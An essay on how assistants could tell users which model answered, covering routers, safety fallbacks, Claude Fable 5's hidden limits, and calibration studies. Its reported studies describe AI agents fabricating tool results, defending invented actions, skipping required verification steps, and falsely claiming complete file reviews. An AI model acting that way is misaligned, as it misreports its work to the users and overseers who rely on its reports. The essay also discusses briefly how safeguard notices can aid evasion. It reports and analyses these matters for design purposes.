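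The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on most of the objects in one group and never outside it, more players chose correctly as the game went on. In another version, where Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the others, the share of correct choices stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs explain part of the difficulty. Accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin's chance *p* of being right is above 80%, because 4*p* must exceed 16(1 − *p*). Outside the troublesome group, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent. With no errors outside the group, it would have earned 4 cents. Even a player who knew the boundary perfectly would have gained little from it, and every unexpected loss looked like evidence against the correct rule.

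Marvin was far simpler than a language model, and players saw the result of each choice immediately. People who use an assistant for real work usually get less feedback. If a few stray errors prevented learning in the game, designers shouldn't expect users to work out a model's error boundary just by using it.

### Uneven abilities

The best-known demonstration that language models have an awkward error boundary is an experiment with GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants some tasks that GPT-4 could do well and others beyond its abilities. According to Saßmannshausen and Wagener's summary, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better than those without it on the first kind of task, but did worse on the second. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven boundary the "jagged frontier". The experiment is now historical, since current models can do much that GPT-4 could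 not.

Newer results show that the boundary between what models can and can't do is partly regular. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested agents on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each question required two to five linked look-ups, according to its designers. With the whole folder available, six leading models answered 92 to 100% of the two-step questions correctly, but only 38 to 71% of the five-step ones. Checking answers that combine many facts is therefore a useful but imperfect rule. The five-step figures come from just seven questions, asked three times each.

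A companion test of six models on charts produced an exception. Five of the models answered every one-step question correctly and 91 to 96% of the two-step questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92.6% of the two-step questions but only 67.6% of the one-step ones. Someone who had learned from another model to trust simple chart readings would have trusted Gemini on the type of question it got wrong more often.

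The kind of work matters too. In SOP-Bench, a collection of office procedures that Schabert and Peters used, the best score in its original tests ranged from 57% to 100% depending on the business area. No combination of model and agent software was best in every area.

Designers can tell users about a regular weakness, such as trouble with long chains of facts, but they can't turn it into a label that changes from "right" to "wrong" when an answer goes wrong.

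### When the record is missing or wrong

The software's record makes a mode display reliable, but that record can be inaccurate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) tested what models do when a tool gives them nothing usable. In each of its 1,024 test items, the model had to call a tool, such as a look-up in a company's internal system, and the tool failed in one of eight ways.

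None of the responses was dishonest when the tool returned the status "error", but 45.3% were dishonest when it returned "ok" with a value that was empty, out of date, cut short or otherwise unusable. A response counted as dishonest if the model asserted a value it had not received, or declined and cited an invented rule or limitation.

Here the status is a mode display for the model. It helps when it shows the failure, and does harm when it shows success just because the call went through. Sethi and colleagues also examined nine software frameworks for building agents, and none specified what a model should do when a tool fails. To give users an accurate "search failed" label, a designer should first make sure the search tool reports the failure, then send the same status to both the model and the screen.

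Some states are not recorded anywhere, such as the server faults that Anthropic took weeks to find. Whether an answer is correct is usually not recorded either. Software can check some answers, for example by running a program against its tests, and display the result. There is usually no comparable test for a contract summary or career advice.

### The same state, different behaviour

A model's identity determines some of its behaviour. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked models 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash always chose red. The researchers could tell 25 models apart with 99% accuracy from their answers to ten multiple-choice questions of this sort.

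These questions have no wrong answer, however, and a model that consistently prefers blue may still work inconsistently. Schabert and Peters found that models sometimes skipped a written procedure without any sign of it in the result. When checking a business customer's identity, the models reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without calling enough of the prescribed tools to count as following the procedure. The strongest of the four, Kimi K2.5, did this for 48% of its correct answers, and it called none of the verification tools in those cases. When software released the procedure one step at a time, the share fell to between 0% and 8%.

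A label reading "identity check: on" would have been true in both versions, but it would have been good evidence that the check took place only in the second. An autopilot's mode is informative because it constrains the machine, so designers who want a similarly informative label often have to add the constraint themselves.

A model's name may also be too coarse to identify its operating state, because a provider can change the hidden settings behind that name, as *Forty Questions* (2026) notes.

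### Asking the model about itself

Users often try to learn an assistant's state by asking it. The same model then produces both the answer and the report about it, so the display is no longer separate from what it displays.

Language models often give incomplete or wrong answers about their own identity. Yan and colleagues asked the 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their developer interfaces. Of the 250 replies, 20 gave the exact model, and all 20 came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3. Another 56% gave only part of the identity, such as the company, and 25% named a different company's product. Claude Sonnet 5 answered "GPT-5" all ten times, so asking it again would have made a user more confident in a wrong answer.

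*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports better results from an earlier experiment, in which four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its exact name. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four, never got its family wrong. The two experiments worded their questions differently, so they don't establish that Claude became worse at naming its family, but they give designers a reason not to assume that newer models will be better.

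A company can put the correct name in the system prompt for the model to repeat. The reply is as reliable as the prompt, which the software must update after every fallback. A label written directly by the software is simpler, and the model can't misstate it.

A model's reports about its own actions are a more serious problem, because people use them to decide what to check. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues), and that it defended the fabrications when users challenged them. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and reduced such claims by rewarding the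 model for admitting failure on impossible tasks.

Their own test suggests the problem persists in models newer than o3. They gave agents running on twelve recent models five large review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers compared each final report with the record of the agent's tool calls, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

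| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed at least one file and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed at least one file and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed at least one file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

When the review was incomplete, the report was misleading in 80% of cases, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Making agents delegate work to helper agents led them to open more files, but most reports on reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

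Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, and smaller collections of files had not reliably produced the behaviour. The percentages therefore don't apply to every request to read a document. They do show that, on a long job, an agent's claim to have read everything is weak evidence that it has.

The record of tool calls was much better evidence. The researchers had planted defects in the files and knew which lines an agent needed to recognise each one. The agent reported the defect 83% of the time when all those lines had reached the model, and 2% of the time when any were missing. A product could use the same record to show "31 of 40 files opened". A count of lines read would be more informative, because in 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the text.

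Sometimes the surrounding software causes the false report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found rates of fabricated tool use from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, most of them now old. In nearly all the proprietary-model cases it examined, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. The answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result, although the software had a reliable record that no tool had run.

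### Training, stability and delayed errors

Unlike pilots, most users of an assistant start without training, and what they learn can go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Saßmannshausen and Wagener illustrated the weaknesses of language models with failures to count letters and scores below 2% on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. Those scores came from models such as GPT-4o, and later models have far surpassed them. A user who memorised these weaknesses would now distrust many correct answers.

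Training also works better when people find out about their mistakes. An assistant often gives them no sign of a mistake, because a wrong answer can read just like a right one.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested this on factual questions by removing the thing each question was about. A question such as "When did it open?" has no single answer without knowing what "it" is. The five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were less accurate than their answers to the complete questions, and the wording gave users no warning.

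Sánchez describes a similar experience outside a controlled test. While helping to prepare his paper, Claude Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results along with three false statements about the paper's design. He found the errors by comparing the statements with his own files. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how correct numbers can make an invented explanation next to them more believable.

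Findings that depend on people correcting their own mistakes are risky to apply to language models. In experiments with the vi text editor, experts could tolerate mode errors partly because they saw stray letters and deleted them. Users can be as tolerant of an assistant's errors only when they can also see and reverse them, as in a draft they will reread anyway.

### Confidence as a displayed state

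Well-calibrated confidence might seem to solve the problem. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Software could then display the model's confidence like any other state, and users could check low-confidence answers.

Some current models' stated confidence comes fairly close to their accuracy. In the financial documents test, Sánchez asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents available, Claude Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or higher. Those ratings averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of the answers were right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, and two of them were better calibrated than the person who took the same test.

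As with older confidence scores, though, good calibration doesn't ensure that the low ratings fall on the wrong answers. The more practical test is how many errors a user would catch by checking the low-rated answers. When the agents had to search the whole folder, Fable 5 rated 118 answers, 37 of them below 90, and those 37 included 14 of the 23 wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 5 of its 123 answers below 90, and those included 4 of the 26 wrong answers.

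The test also recorded an ordinary operating condition, each agent's limited search budget. If the budget ran out, the software required an answer. Readers can compare the two signals using the published results.

| Answers the user checks | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers to check | GPT-5.6 Sol: errors caught | Fable 5: answers to check | Fable 5: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a rating below 90 | 5 of 123 | 4 of 26 | 37 of 118 | 14 of 23 |
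| Those given after the search budget ran out | 25 of 123 | 14 of 26 | 67 of 122 | 19 of 27 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing that the search had run out was much more useful than knowing the model's confidence. For Fable 5, the confidence rating was more efficient, because a larger share of the answers it flagged were wrong. The samples are small and the cut-off of 90 is arbitrary, so other tests could give different results. Still, a message such as "answered before finishing its search" needs no self-assessment from the model and seems a promising cue to test.

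Similar confidence ratings also corresponded to different accuracy on different tasks. On the chart questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average rating of 97.9 and was right 97% of the time. On the financial questions, when given only the relevant documents, it gave an average rating of 98.5 but was right 83% of the time. An audit found that the scoring software had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, so the real gap is probably smaller. Wrong answers with high ratings were still common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

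Users also can't apply one correction to every model's confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than random guessing with calibrated confidence. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

Confidence can be a useful estimate for a particular model on a particular kind of task, once someone has measured it there. But it differs from a cockpit mode because it can be high when the answer is wrong, even if the software is working properly.

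### Cockpits were never that simple

An engineer could object that this comparison makes cockpits look too orderly. Woods and Sarter report that airlines taught pilots only "basic" modes during their conversion courses and left them to learn the others on ordinary flights. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic. Modes with the same purpose had different names on different aircraft, and some training managers said their pilots didn't use certain features.

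Automation could also hide trouble while displaying the correct mode. If ice built up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot could compensate without alerting the crew until it reached the limit of its authority, leaving them to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft. Woods and Sarter point out that a human pilot would have mentioned the growing effort. They wanted displays to show the automation's current mode, when it was having difficulty, and what it would do next.

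The objection is right about pilots, who had incomplete knowledge of their machines. Much of the research is about how people manage with such incomplete knowledge, so its findings about attention, expectation and surprise are more relevant to assistants than the list of six premises suggests. The idea of showing a machine's growing difficulty also applies well to assistants. An agent's software can record how much of its search budget or context window remains, and could warn the user before either runs out.

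The objection overlooks that although the autopilot's specification was too long for pilots to learn, engineers could consult it, and a program like Rushby's could search a simplified version of it for surprises. No language model has a specification that lists which questions it will answer wrongly. Better training or a clearer display could have given pilots a fact that was already in the machine, but for most of an assistant's answers, there is no such fact to teach or display.

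### A checklist for borrowing a finding

The designer should first name the exact state that the cue will show, such as "the model received pages 1 to 40 of 80", because "reliability" is too vague to test.

| Question | How to find out | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the states that matter? | Draw the state diagram and look for events that it omits | Describe known weaknesses, and test whether users can learn them |
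| Does the software have an accurate record of the state? | Cause each state deliberately, including failures, and inspect the record | Fix the record, or display "not measured" |
| Does the state change the result predictably? | Ask the same questions several times in each state | Enforce the behaviour in software, or give a measured rate |
| Does the display copy the record without relying on the model's account? | Change the state without telling the model, and see whether the display changes | Build the display from the software's log |
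| Did the people in the original study know their system about as well as the assistant's users will? | Compare their training, and ask users to predict what the assistant will do | Repeat the study with untrained users |
| Will users soon find out if they misread the cue? | Follow some errors until somebody discovers them | Put a check before any serious consequence |

If the record is missing or the display depends on the model's own account, a more noticeable cue will only draw attention to unreliable information. Differences in training or feedback are less of an obstacle. The designer can still borrow the idea, but can't assume the effect will be the same size.

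The finding that pilots failed to look at 30 to 40% of mode changes passes the questions about the machine when applied to a label for a fallback model. It is a good reason to expect many users to miss the label, although the percentage could be quite different for people reading a chat. The vibrating wristband could alert a user that an agent has stopped for approval, because the software records that. It would work less well as an alarm for wrong answers. If it had been set to vibrate when GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence below 90, it would have missed 22 of the 26 errors in the financial test.

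## Deciding whether to tell users that the model has changed

Software that passes a message to another model normally has an accurate record of the switch, so the provider can choose whether to tell the user. OpenAI and Anthropic both told users little at first about some changes to the model answering them, but later told them more. OpenAI made these changes mostly to match each question with a suitable model, while Anthropic made them to prevent misuse. Deciding whether to tell users is harder when the goal is to prevent misuse, because a notice also informs people who want to get around a restriction.

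### OpenAI's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT decided whether each message needed a model that reasons at length or could go to a faster one. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of routing dated from around 2018, and that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had used a router too.

The GPT-5 launch went badly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the router that chooses between versions of GPT-5 had been down for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. People who got poor answers that day could reasonably have blamed the model. According to the technology news site The Decoder, users also complained that the router was opaque, that it didn't always pick the most capable version, and that OpenAI had removed the older GPT-4o without warning. Some suspected OpenAI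 of sending expensive questions to cheaper models.

OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and ChatGPT began to show the model's name when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button. People mostly go to that button when they already dislike an answer, so users who are about to rely on a bad answer are the least likely to see the name.

The router led more people to use reasoning models. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, published in The Decoder, cites Altman's figures that use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The figures don't show whether the extra reasoning went to the questions that needed it. They suggest that few people choose a reasoning model when they have to select it themselves, so a menu is not a full substitute for a router.

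### Switching models in sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Turley (2025), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

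A notice given on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. It can also mislead them if the system chooses a model separately for each message. Suppose a user gets an unusually formal reply to a message about a bereavement and asks, "Which model are you?" The question is not emotional, so the router may send it to the default model, which could truthfully give its own name. The user would then wrongly conclude that the default model had written the earlier reply. Models also often misstate their own identity, so the software would have to supply the name.

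A reasonable argument for discretion is that telling users the software has classified their conversation as emotional could embarrass them or feel like a rejection. But a small label with the model's name could at least help them understand why the tone had changed, without giving the reason for the switch.

### How ChatGPT handles switching now

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. In the release note, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI presented the change as a way to "maximize choice". The Decoder, drawing on a report in WIRED, gives other reasons, which could all be true as well. An unnamed source said automatic switching had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. OpenAI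 told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

For those users, the change also stopped ChatGPT from forwarding messages that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests. Someone who had learned during the autumn that ChatGPT slowed down to reason about hard questions would now get a quick answer, and would have to read the release notes to find out why.

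Paying users kept the router for a while, but OpenAI gradually made it less visible. In March 2026, it put automatic switching behind a "Configure" option in the menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of October, users with GPT-6 set the amount of thinking with a slider. Business users still had a setting that adds thinking automatically, but Plus and Pro subscribers on the web did not. ChatGPT also still switches automatically when a user reaches a usage limit.

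It can still be hard to find out which model is answering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, in a rollout that began in early October. At the end of that month, OpenAI's help page listed their model as GPT-5.6 Luna. One page may have been out of date, or the rollout may have been unfinished. Free users could not tell from the documentation which model they were using. Showing the model's name on each answer would tell them immediately.

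### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said in its launch post that safety checks would send some requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checks covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request was rerouted, and expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

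The launch post did not mention another set of limits, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. These limits applied to requests about developing leading language models, such as designing the chips or software for training them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it was responding, or making small changes to the model itself.

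*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of traffic affected within those organisations would be much larger. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Even if they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%.

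Criticism began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). By 11 June, Anthropic had announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

### The arguments for and against hiding them

Anthropic's reason for the limits was different from its reason for hiding them. The current version of its *System Card* (2026) attributes the limits to a concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though the company was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the people most willing to break them.

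In its statement of 11 June, Anthropic explained why it had kept the safeguards hidden. ClaudeDevs reproduced the statement in full in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. A visible safeguard gives people feedback they can use to probe it, so it has to be more robust, which takes time and means flagging more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 sooner and interfere with fewer legitimate users. It warned that making the limits visible would mean more false alarms while it improved the checks.

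This argument is serious because visibility partly burdens people who have done nothing wrong, but it also tells them which answers were affected. In an invented example, an AI researcher sends 1,000 requests, and hidden limits weaken 30 of the answers. If 80% of weakened answers and 10% of ordinary ones are poor, the researcher gets 24 poor answers from the limits and 97 from ordinary mistakes. About one poor answer in five is deliberate, but the researcher can't tell which, and so doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, which makes sense after an ordinary mistake, or use another model, which is better after a deliberate one. If a visible check flagged three times as many requests, 90 would go to Opus 4.8, but the researcher would know which 90 and could treat every other poor answer as an ordinary mistake.

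Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made a similar point in Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible checks for cybersecurity and biology, even oversensitive ones, but said he could not trust a model that might become less intelligent without notice. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Developers who replied to Anthropic's statement also objected that they compare models by running them on their own tasks, and that a hidden intervention makes the results impossible to interpret.

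Other critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the limits visible does not address that concern. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert credited the company with correcting itself quickly but thought this did not fully restore trust.

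Anthropic's treatment of biology also weakens the case for secrecy. It feared catastrophic misuse there, yet it used visible checks from the start and accepted many false alarms. If visible checks were adequate for biological weapons, it is hard to see why a less certain risk needed hidden ones. Anthropic could answer that it hid the limits to spare legitimate AI developers from broad checks, but broad checks can be narrowed. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company initially blocked almost all biology queries, and that an update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

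### What users and developers see now

The fallback model depends on the selected model and the topic. The following table combines information from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Selected model | Higher-risk cybersecurity | Higher-risk biology | Some development of leading AI models |
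|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

The Claude apps show a notice, label the answer, and leave the menu on the weaker model unless the user changes it back. If the user does, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the same check again.

Leaving the menu on the weaker model keeps the menu's label accurate and avoids changing the model back and forth without the user's involvement. But a user who forgets the switch may ask the weaker model a dozen unrelated questions. OpenAI's safety router avoided that by switching for one message at a time, but its changes were easier to miss. A designer could keep Claude's approach and offer to return to the original model when the user changes the subject.

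Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can revise the message or send it to a weaker model. Most people probably never find this setting, since switching is on by default.

OpenAI has also moved towards telling users. Early in 2026, it was rerouting some requests from its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex after cybersecurity checks, and a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted the company's plan to add notifications. By June, OpenAI had a message explaining that a request needed additional safety checks and might take longer. The user could wait or retry with the faster but less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promised not to switch models silently through this control.

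The message may appear because of a user's earlier requests rather than the current one. If an account has sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional checks on everything the account sends to certain models. A programmer who sees the message while asking for a recipe could waste time trying to work out what was wrong with that request. Separate wording for the two cases would help, but it would also reveal to a malicious user that OpenAI had noticed the account.

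By default, Claude does not switch models for developers who build products on it. It blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can set up a fallback, which the response then records. The blocked request still returns status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code could treat a refusal as a normal, perhaps empty, answer. The failed tools that reported "ok" in the study by Sethi and colleagues had the same fault. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a safer arrangement, in which developers receive an error with the code "cyber_policy".

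Users of the developer's product see a record in the response only if the developer displays it. Someone using a law firm's assistant, for example, may never learn that a fallback model answered.

### When a better model gives worse results

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) used the Marvin game to show that a more accurate AI can lower the combined performance of the person and the AI. The new version may fail in places where users have learned to trust the old one. Yet providers tend to treat upgrades as good news, and only switches to weaker models as something to explain.

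Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about a set of documents. The old model gets 80 right and fails on all 20 that involve scanned tables. An experienced user checks those 20 by hand and ends up with 100 right answers. The new model gets 90 right. It can read the tables, but it makes mistakes on 10 questions about dates that the old model answered correctly. The user still checks the tables and trusts the dates, and so ends up with 90 right answers, 10 fewer than before, even though the model itself gets 10 more right.

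Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

In the example, compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. A different update could also reach 90 right answers by fixing half of the mistakes with tables and adding no new ones. Its compatibility would be 100%, and the user would still get everything right. Bansal and colleagues tested machine-learning models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalizing the new model during training for errors that the old model had not made.

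A notice that "a more accurate model is now available" would not help the user in the example, and might make them trust the dates even more. A notice that the new model "reads scanned tables better but makes more mistakes with dates" would show them what to do differently. To write that, a provider has to run both models on the same questions and sort the new errors by kind, because a single overall score would hide them.

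The effect is probably weaker for casual chat users, who rarely get enough feedback to learn where a model fails and so have less to unlearn. It is likely stronger for developers and professionals who have tested a model on their own work, and who may prefer to keep a model whose weaknesses they know. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT, users who had selected "Latest" moved to the new model, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. Free and Go users did not have that choice.

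A fallback creates the same difficulty suddenly, in the middle of a task. Someone who has stopped checking Fable 5's calculations may not think to start again when Opus 4.8 takes over. Telling users just the new model's name helps only those who know how the two models differ.

### Weighing the options

| Option | What the user can do | How often it interrupts | What it reveals to someone probing a safeguard |
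|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing, except guess | Never | Least |
| Notice on request | Investigate an answer that already seems odd | Only when the user asks | The model used, if they ask and the reply is accurate |
| Label on each answer | See which model wrote it, and sort or recheck answers later | Never, but it is easy to overlook | Every switch |
| Pause and ask | Wait, revise the request, or accept a weaker model | At every switch | Every switch |

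When a provider switches models because of cost, speed or a usage limit, the last column hardly matters. Users might learn to phrase questions so that they get more reasoning, which would cost the provider money but wouldn't endanger anyone. Providers therefore have little reason not to label every answer in these cases. The label takes little space and lets users test suspicions like those about OpenAI's router.

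Telling users that a safety check has changed the model can help some of them evade the check, but a provider can limit what the notice reveals. It can name the model that answered and the broad subject area without explaining what in the request triggered the check. Broad checks, review of repeated attempts and special access for approved professionals can then replace some of the protection that secrecy would have given. Secretly and deliberately reducing the quality of an answer is the worst choice for honest users, who may spend hours trying to correct it.

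A label is unlikely to be enough when a switch could have serious consequences. Airline pilots often failed to look at the mode display when it changed, and people skimming a chat may miss a label too. A separate notice at the moment of the switch should work better, provided it is rare. With fallbacks in 5% of sessions, someone who starts ten sessions a day would see a notice about every two days, which seems tolerable. A biologist who saw one in nearly every session would soon stop reading them, so reducing false alarms also makes the notice more effective.

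Pausing gives the user the most control but can waste hours. If a coding agent stops at midnight because a file it read triggered a check, the developer may find in the morning that nothing has happened since. If it continues on a weaker model, the code may be worse. Neither is always right, so the software should ask which the user prefers before a long job starts. Whatever the answer, it should pause before any action that can't be undone.

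For ordinary chat, the best combination is probably a label on every answer and a short notice when the model changes. The notice should state a consequence, for example "Opus 4.8 answered this. Its training data end in January 2026." Experiments have not yet compared these options, so a designer should test whether the notice makes people more likely to check the answers that need checking, and whether they remember seeing it.

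### Verifying which model answered

All of these notices depend on the provider being honest and keeping accurate records. Researchers and engineers have proposed ways for outsiders to check the notices.

One way to detect a model change is to identify the model from its answers to multiple-choice questions, as Yan and colleagues did. A customer could run such a test regularly. However, the test identifies only the model that answers it, and a router could send the test questions to one model and the customer's real work to another. Random testing would also be a poor way to find rare interventions. If a limit affects 0.03% of requests, a tester who sends ordinary requests at random needs about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would still have to recognise the effect.

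Another proposal uses cryptography. A provider would publish a digital fingerprint of a model, and secure hardware would sign a statement that a computer had loaded the model with that fingerprint. Alternatively, the provider could attach a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint had produced a given answer, without revealing the model. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, which makes this method impractical for large models at present. Signed statements require less computation, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

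Proof of a model's identity would not necessarily have exposed the original limits in Fable 5. If Anthropic had weakened an answer by altering the prompt, the model would still have been Fable 5 and the proof would have been valid. To expose hidden limits, a signed record would also have to cover the instructions the provider added and any adjustments it made while the model generated the answer. Providers may be reluctant to reveal those, but they could sign a simpler statement that they had applied no restriction to that request, and an independent auditor could check a sample of these statements.
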